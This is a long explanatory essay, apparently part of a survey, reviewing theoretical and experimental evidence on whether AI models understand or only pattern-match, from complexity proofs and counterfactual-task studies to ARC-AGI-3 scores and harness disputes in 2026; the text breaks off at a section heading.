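The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. Someone has samples of inputs, each labeled yes or no, and knows that either some short program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Deciding which is true is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Most researchers believe, without proof, that those problems have no fast methods (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fast method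 for Ingenia's task would also solve the original problem, because one could give it the samples and check whether the program it found beat chance. They conclude that Ingenia's task has no fast method, and that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in this reasoning. The puzzle's samples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas Ingenia's come from people. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess), so a method might learn it well and still fail on the puzzle. Guerzhoy also shows that every step of the proof still holds after replacing "what people did" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image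 collection. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago. The same argument would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

This objection seems to refute the proof but not its conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues did prove that some sources of data can't be learned by any efficient method, which computer scientists had accepted since the 1980s. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the conclusion false, and the success of current models doesn't prove it false either, since intractability concerns how the required computation grows as situations become more complex. Someone might repair the proof by showing that part of human behaviour is as hard to learn as the puzzle, perhaps because people can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that they can, since people need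 pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include the written steps, learning may become easier.

The objection came out in 2026 in the journal that had published the proof. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the best-known sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they imply. Many of them amount to the claim that a network could produce human-level language but cannot learn to do so from a feasible amount of data. None is close to having a proof. Guerzhoy also argues that, because a physical process on Earth produced beings who speak, anyone who thinks no feasible process could do this must believe either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a fair reply to the most sweeping claims, but it has less force against the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, which is about learning from samples of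 behaviour, because evolution did not work from such samples.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

The criticism that models "only interpolate" between their examples can also be tested mathematically. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tests it using the usual geometric definition, in which a new case counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the examples, the set of all their weighted averages. If each case is a single number, the hull is the range from the smallest example to the largest. If each case is a pair of numbers, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Everything outside the hull is extrapolation. For the straight line fitted to examples at 1, 2 and 3, an input of 2.5 is interpolation and an input of 10 is extrapolation.

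An image consists of thousands of numbers, each of which is a dimension. A case lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every example in even one direction, and more dimensions offer more directions in which to be extreme. Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that, for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N examples tends to 1 as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100, that threshold is already about 11 trillion examples.

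Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, which are not spread evenly through a ball. They used the raw pixels and then the 512 numbers that represent each image inside a trained network. With 10 of those 512 numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did.

Taken literally, "it only interpolates" is therefore false of almost any modern system. But this is a weak defence of the systems, because the definition no longer separates easy cases from hard ones. For a network trained on photographs of pets, a new photograph of a cat and an X-ray of a wrist both count as extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input is inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, a 2020 study of the same test,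 had already called the calculation useless when there are more dimensions than examples. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images fall outside the hull but calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited", which is compatible with the critics' suspicion that models do well only near their examples.

"Interpolation" also has a second technical meaning. Researchers say that a model is in the "interpolation regime" when it fits every training example exactly. Such a model can still be extrapolating on every new case. For example, the curve that gave 604 instead of 100 passed through all three example points, but it was extrapolating when it gave that answer.

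Critics can make their point better in terms of distribution shift, by asking which changes between training and use a system can handle and what information it needs to do so.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

Suppose a model learns to detect infections from patients' temperatures. Fever and infection go together in its training data, so the correlation is all it needs. Then a hospital uses it on a ward where everyone takes a drug that lowers fever. The model could stop relying on temperature if it had learned that infection causes fever and what the drug does, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether the drug removed the infection as well.

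Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent observes part of its environment and makes a decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and the environment. A causal model of the environment lists which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. A shift is an intervention that sets or alters a variable, as the drug does. The agent is told which shift has happened. Its regret is the payoff it loses compared with the best possible policy.

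If the agent has no regret under any such shift or random mixture of shifts, then in almost all environments its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff. If its regret is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can work out good decisions after a shift. Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", meaning a learned causal model.

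The assumptions are demanding. The agent's decision must not change the variables that affect its payoff, which excludes most things people call agents, though Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this condition. The agent must also have low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, and this condition is harder to drop. Nobody could check it for a medical program in a real hospital, let alone for a chatbot.

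Both defenders and critics of AI can use the theorem. It ties robustness to causal knowledge without showing that any existing system has either, so a critic can argue that a system which has learned only correlations must fail under some shift. More data of the same kind may not help, because fever and infection could have the same correlation whichever one caused the other.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

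A later theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which action a taken in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the state, can get from any state to any other, and receives goals made up of sub-goals in sequence, possibly with alternatives ("repair the machine, or find an engineer and report it"). The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent must succeed at every goal of depth up to n at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

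|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth when n = 100 and within 0.007 when n = 10,000.

In the proof, a researcher offers the agent a series of bets. For example, suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with a probability the researcher doesn't know. The researcher gives the robot the goal of having the door open either at most r times in 100 presses or more than r times, and the robot's first move commits it to one of the two. A good agent picks the likelier alternative. If the door opens 30% of the time, that is "more than r" when r is below 30 and "at most r" when r is 30 or higher, so the researcher can vary r and work out the probability from where the robot switches. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a full model of the environment without looking inside the robot. An imperfect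 agent may switch a little early or late, which causes the error in the model.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only one-step goals needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to reach the target, but not how likely. An agent with longer goals can still fail to learn about rare events. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 can be almost 0.005, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. This fits the critics' complaint about errors that come without warning.

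In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, at least in a very small world.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two further assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided that δ is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing. The agent may also see its surroundings imperfectly or not at all. This second extension is weaker than it sounds, because the proof uses goals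 for which the agent makes one informed choice at the start and can then wander at random, and it may reach its goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if slow success counts for less.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't establish understanding in the internal-structure sense. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. A gigantic table listing a good action for every goal and history, much like Block's table of conversations, would also meet the conditions.

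The theorem also implies less about robustness than its title might suggest, because an agent that handles a very wide range of tasks could still fail when its surroundings change. Suppose a warning light and an alarm in the robot's building always come on at the same time. The robot can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing whether the light triggers the alarm or the alarm triggers the light. But if an electrician disconnects the alarm, the robot can't predict whether the light will still work. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

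## Experiments that alter a familiar task

The theorems describe idealised agents. Researchers can test whether a particular chatbot has learned a rule, or only a pattern that usually gives the same answers, by changing the task in a way that leaves the rule intact. A child who can add should get the right total whether the numbers count apples or bricks. If such a change greatly affects the chatbot's answers, it was probably relying on something other than the rule.

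An early and famous test of this kind showed that a horse called Clever Hans answered questions by watching people's faces. In Germany in 1904, admirers had hailed him as the first thinking animal. He gave his answers by tapping a hoof, and he seemed able to do sums, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Some observers suspected a hoax, but Hans could also perform when his trainer was away, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed. People gave him this signal without meaning to, and Pfungst gave it even when he tried not to.

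Neither of Pfungst's changes made the sums harder, so a horse that could do arithmetic should have coped with both. Hans also passed a control in which his trainer was absent, but that could only rule out signals from the trainer.

### Methods from the study of babies and animals

Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the survey of the debate over understanding with Krakauer, uses Hans to argue that AI research needs better controls. Mitchell made the case in a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and then in an online essay, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. A journal version by Mitchell followed in *AI Magazine* in 2026. It proposes six principles, which in paraphrase are:

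1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in animals and machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other ways the subject could have succeeded.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse the errors, and publish negative results.

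Mitchell illustrates the second principle with a dispute about babies. In 2007, researchers reported that babies as young as six months prefer helpful characters. The babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the triangle. In 2012, a second group of researchers noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene but not in the other. When it bounced in both, the babies' choices split evenly. The first group replied with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth.

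The fifth principle is that tests should be fair to the subject. Jean Piaget concluded that babies under about nine months do not know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for a toy under a cloth. Later psychologists suggested that the babies may know this but forget about the toy, or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it. A subject can therefore fail a test because of a demand unrelated to the ability being tested.

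### Changing the rules of arithmetic

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks, each with a familiar version and a "counterfactual" version that kept the reasoning but changed an assumption. They swapped the knights and bishops in chess, retuned guitars, and invented a programming language that differs from Python only in numbering list items from 1 instead of 0.

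The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in other bases. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In the sum 27 + 34, 7 and 4 make eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so the column gives 2 and carries 1. The answer is 62, where base 10 would give 61. Except for when a column carries, the procedure is the one children learn at school. The table gives the percentage of sums that OpenAI's GPT-4 got right in 2023.

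| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 might have missed the instruction to use base 9. To check, Wu and colleagues gave it numbers in base 9 and asked for the next one, which tests whether it carries at the right point. It got 90% right, so it was mostly following the instruction. GPT-4 also did better on sums in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare. This suggests that its skill in a base depended on how often it had encountered sums in that base.

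The last column shows that GPT-4's score rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when it was given 16 examples in base 9. A program that had only stored base-10 sums would gain little from those examples. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained, but they also found that models which did better on the familiar tasks usually did better on the altered ones. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, which fits the results better than either explanation alone.

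Wu and colleagues did not test people, most of whom would also be slow and error-prone at base-9 addition. They acknowledge that an altered task may be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity, and they guess that people can do such tasks given enough time. That seems right for someone who understands carrying and has pencil and paper. GPT-4 had something like pencil and paper when it was prompted to work step by step, but without examples it still got most of the base-9 sums wrong.

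### Changing the numbers, or adding a useless fact

GSM8K is a popular set of school word problems that need only the four basic operations. A model might do well on it because the questions, or close copies, were in its training data. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. In a further version, they added a clause that looks relevant but has no bearing on the answer. They tested 25 models, all of them now old. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of them:

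| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Useless clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered the small models' scores by several points and GPT-4o's by almost nothing. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the original questions were in some models' training data. However, other researchers object to their statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions. The middle column is therefore only weak evidence against the small models and no evidence against GPT-4o.

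The irrelevant clause hurt performance far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. They seem to have learned that a number after "but" in a word problem should usually be subtracted, which is a shortcut like BERT's.

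Some of the added clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview gave $39, the difference for the items left after the donations. A careful person might wonder whether the donations mattered. Another of o1-preview's mistakes is harder to excuse. When a question stated what school supplies cost now, added that prices were 10% lower last year, and asked what the buyer should pay now, o1-preview subtracted the 10%.

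Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who really understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change. This may well be true, but they report no test of schoolchildren. In school problems nearly every number matters, and children who have learned to expect this might subtract the small kiwis too.

### Common and uncommon answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if training mostly rewards a language model for predicting likely text, the model should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found this effect repeatedly. For example, GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one.

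The main example is a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded such messages correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is an internet convention and is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, though the two are equally easy to undo. GPT-4 perfectly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was encoded with a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

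The same thing happened with arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

GPT-4 must have made these errors by applying the rule inexactly and guessing part of the text. People also use expectations to fill in what they can't make out, such as a smudged letter, but a cipher leaves nothing unclear to a reader who applies the rule exactly. Such errors are dangerous because they can go unnoticed. The apocalypse sentence is fluent, and nothing in it would alert a reader who couldn't see the original.

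McCoy and colleagues deliberately left out the effects of later training, which has since become much more important. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the team tested o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. It did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate when the text was more likely. This is probably the most useful result of the group for a critic, because it suggests that a model can score better without using a different method.

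### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often ask a student to define a term, since a person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference depends on people misunderstanding concepts in a limited number of ways. A good exam question is one that nobody with any of those misunderstandings would get right. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it may pass the exam and still lack the concept. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages.

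They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use each concept they had defined correctly:

- When they judged whether something was an example of the concept, the failure rate was 0.55. This is on a scale where 1 means guessing, so they got a little over a quarter of the judgements wrong.
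- When they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40% of the time.
- When they had to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, they also failed 40% of the time.

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. In a separate experiment, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged their own work. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. This suggests that models can become much more consistent, although a model can be consistently wrong.

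The comparison with people is again the weak point. Mancoridis and colleagues present failures that they think no one who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But they had no human control group, and plenty of economics students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and still misapply it. To address the worry that a definition is too easy a test, they also tried counting a model as having passed only if it classified some examples correctly too. Later performance was only modestly better. However, their standard for later performance was strict, because a model had to answer ten further questions correctly. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

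de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, compared arguing with judging arguments. They collected 51 debates, of which 38 were between a person and a model and 13 between two models. In most of them, the models followed a set of formal rules for debating. Five professional annotators, who did not know that some of the debaters were machines, rated the results. In the debates with human players, they rated 51% of the models' arguments as particularly good, compared with 31% of the people's. About 11% of the participants who faced a model with the debating rules said they had changed their minds, which would be roughly three people.

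Four other models then read the transcripts and answered the same questions as the annotators, such as whether a speaker had given any reasons. De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.86 on the questions about arguments. The models' agreement with them ranged from 0 to 0.6. The annotators' choice of winner matched their own scores for the individual arguments 73% of the time, while the models averaged 55%. The annotators called 24% of the debates a draw, and no model called more than 4% a draw.

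De Wynter and Yuan conclude that an agent can debate convincingly without showing that it knows what it is talking about, but their evidence does not fully support this. To avoid bias, they used different models for debating and judging, so they did not show that any single model could debate well but not judge well. The best model's score of 0.6 is also well above chance, and the annotators agreed only weakly, at 0.41, on who had won. The final version of their study appeared in July 2026, but the models it describes are from 2025 or earlier.

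### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The most publicised study of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking*, from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

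The solution is a short rule, and someone who knows it for three discs can apply it to any number. To move n discs, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, and n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

The models had to list every move. They solved small puzzles, did worse as the puzzles grew, and beyond a certain size failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were well below their limit on length. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

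Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the test was at fault. (Lawsen credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing.) Models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and the main models in the study could write at most 64,000 of them. By Lawsen's estimate a move takes about ten tokens:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Fits in 64,000? |
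|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

With 13 or more discs, a model could have learned the rule perfectly and still fail, so those failures are evidence only of the limit. But the limit does not explain the failures with fewer discs. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine discs, when they had used only a small part of their allowance.

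Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early because the lists were getting long. In one replication, a model stopped partway, writing that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", but this is a single anecdote. Slips are another possible explanation. If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time, a list of 10,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being perfect, and at 99.9% the chance is below 0.005%. A person writing out 1,023 moves by hand would probably slip somewhere too, and nobody would conclude from this that the person didn't understand the puzzle.

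Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the answers were correct and used under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state the rule, but this doesn't show that they could have found it themselves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, and McCoy and colleagues would expect a model to get such common text right.

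The river-crossing test had a plainer fault, which is that some of its puzzles had no solution. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. In the larger puzzles the boat held three people, which makes the crossing impossible for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles but scored every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen writes that the models lost points for correctly recognising that these puzzles were unsolvable, but gives no example of a model that did. The unsolvable puzzles have to be excluded from the results whether or not any model recognised the problem.

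The part of Apple's result that still stands is narrower than the paper's title. Models from early 2025 that could state a procedure often could not carry it out over a few hundred steps without running code, and Shojaee and colleagues report that giving them the procedure did not help. In Mitchell's terms, this is at least a failure of performance. It matters a good deal if someone relies on a model to do a long calculation without code, and much less if the model can write and run a program.

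### Newer models and human comparisons

None of these scores comes from a model of late 2026. The systems that now prove new theorems are far more capable than GPT-4, and probably few of them would still subtract the small kiwis. Newer models usually did better in the experiments too. On problems with a useless clause, o1-preview lost 19 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell argues that puzzling, unhumanlike failures persist as the systems improve. But Mitchell's worked example is the kiwi problem, which dates from 2024 and can't support a claim about current models.

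Rerunning the old tests would not settle the matter either. Their questions have been public for years, so a new model may have trained on them, and a perfect score could come from memory. New questions avoid this problem. Shojaee and colleagues mention the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students with new problems each year. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests the 2025 problems were somewhat easier, but the models scored lower. One possible reason is that the 2024 problems were in the training data.

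The best comparisons give people and models the same altered items. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" They shuffled the alphabet, or replaced its letters with symbols such as % and &, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as on the original puzzles, while several GPT models did substantially worse. This answers the objection that anyone would struggle with an unfamiliar version, at least for this task and those models.

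Mitchell's group also tested whether solvers who gave correct answers had found the intended rule. They gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles similar to the ARC-AGI tests but simpler. The solver sees a few coloured grids change, then has to change another grid by the same rule and state the rule. Among correct grids, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. The comparison is slightly unequal, because the models received the colours as numbers and could find numerical patterns that people could not see. But in one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 stated a rule that did not even fit the examples and produced the correct grid by luck, which a test that marked only the grids would have counted as a success.

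The models did much worse when they saw the puzzles as pictures. But in some of those cases they stated the intended rule and then failed because they misjudged the grid's size, so a score based only on the grids would have underrated them.

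## Tests on new problems: puzzle games and open mathematics

A school word problem with new numbers or an added irrelevant detail still resembles thousands of others that a model has read. If AI systems only extend familiar patterns, they should fail when a problem resembles nothing they trained on, or when nobody has written down the answer. Researchers have tested this with secret puzzles and open problems in mathematics.

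### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough examples or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, a program that needs ten million games to reach the chess strength a person reaches in ten thousand is less intelligent than the person, though just as skilled. Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, think slow learning doesn't count against a system's intelligence.

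Chollet based a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, on the definition. Its tasks are like the grid puzzles Mitchell's group gave to people and models, but harder. A hidden rule might be to fill every closed loop with yellow. Every task has a different rule, and solving the tasks requires only ideas people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another.

Language models were very bad at these puzzles for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then o3, a reasoning model that had trained on the public example tasks, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each task, so people needed about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds.

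However, the puzzles may no longer be new to the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports a sign of this in its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Models receive the grids as numbers that stand for colours, and the Foundation's prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the test's code. The Foundation concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training data. It also points out that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. A secret puzzle would then differ only in its details from puzzles the model had trained on.

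A narrow system can also solve some of these grid puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in the 2026 competition. The winning score on the private tasks was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Success on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 is therefore weaker evidence against the critics than it first appeared.

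### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. A player has to experiment, guess what counts as winning, and carry what they learn into later levels, which combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The designers avoided numbers, letters, familiar pictures and similarities to existing games. They published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

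The score depends on how many actions a player takes, since fewer actions mean faster learning. Let h be the number of actions that a typical successful human needed for a level, and a the number that the AI system took. The system's score for the level is

(h / a)²

If the human needed 10 actions and the system took 20, it scores 25%. The formula would give 1% for 100 actions, but ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the human count, so the system would get nothing. A system that beats the human count can earn up to 115% for a level, which can offset lower scores on other levels. (The paper's formula squares this cap, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

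ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. A version of the technical paper dated 20 April lists scores from 0.10% to 0.50% for four leading models. ARC Prize had loosened the human baseline in the meantime, which may explain the difference.

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the 100% for humans means that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, not that testers averaged 100%. All ten testers finished one of the public games, but only two of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, testers completed 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average tester would score 48% under the formula.

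### From 0.26% to 100%

The models' scores rose very quickly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored only 0.43% and 0.18% when ARC Prize analyzed their games in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Later models did far better, but their scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. The scores in the table are percentages, all from private games except the 38.3, which is from the easier public ones.

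| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The standard harness gives every model the same bare interface. After each action, it keeps the model's visible reply but discards its private reasoning. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh at every move. The harness also deletes the oldest part of the record once it grows too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and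 it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize kept the interface bare because a score achieved with custom software partly measures the skill of the people who built the software. In an early trial, software that researchers had built around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that existing models could nearly master the public games if the software made them write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. That is impressive, but the strategy of writing and testing a program came from people.

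The Decoder quotes Chollet's reply to OpenAI in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out software that was made for the test or contains knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that widely shared reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Constantin is right, but the title goes too far. The second harness contains no information about the games. It lets the model remember its own thinking, as the human testers could, and a person who forgot the reason for every move would also play badly. The standard harness is useful for comparing different companies'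 models, but the higher score seems fairer for comparing models with people.

Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had given journalists a score of 98.6% before the launch and then published 99.99%. The full results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggest an innocent explanation, which is that the two figures came from different settings for reasoning effort. Astra scored 98.6% at the highest of the six settings and 99.9% at the third highest. All six scores with that harness were between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the choice of setting hardly affects the conclusion.

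On 96% of levels, Astra, with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average, it used about half as many. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but this expectation held for less than six months.

### What Astra wrote down

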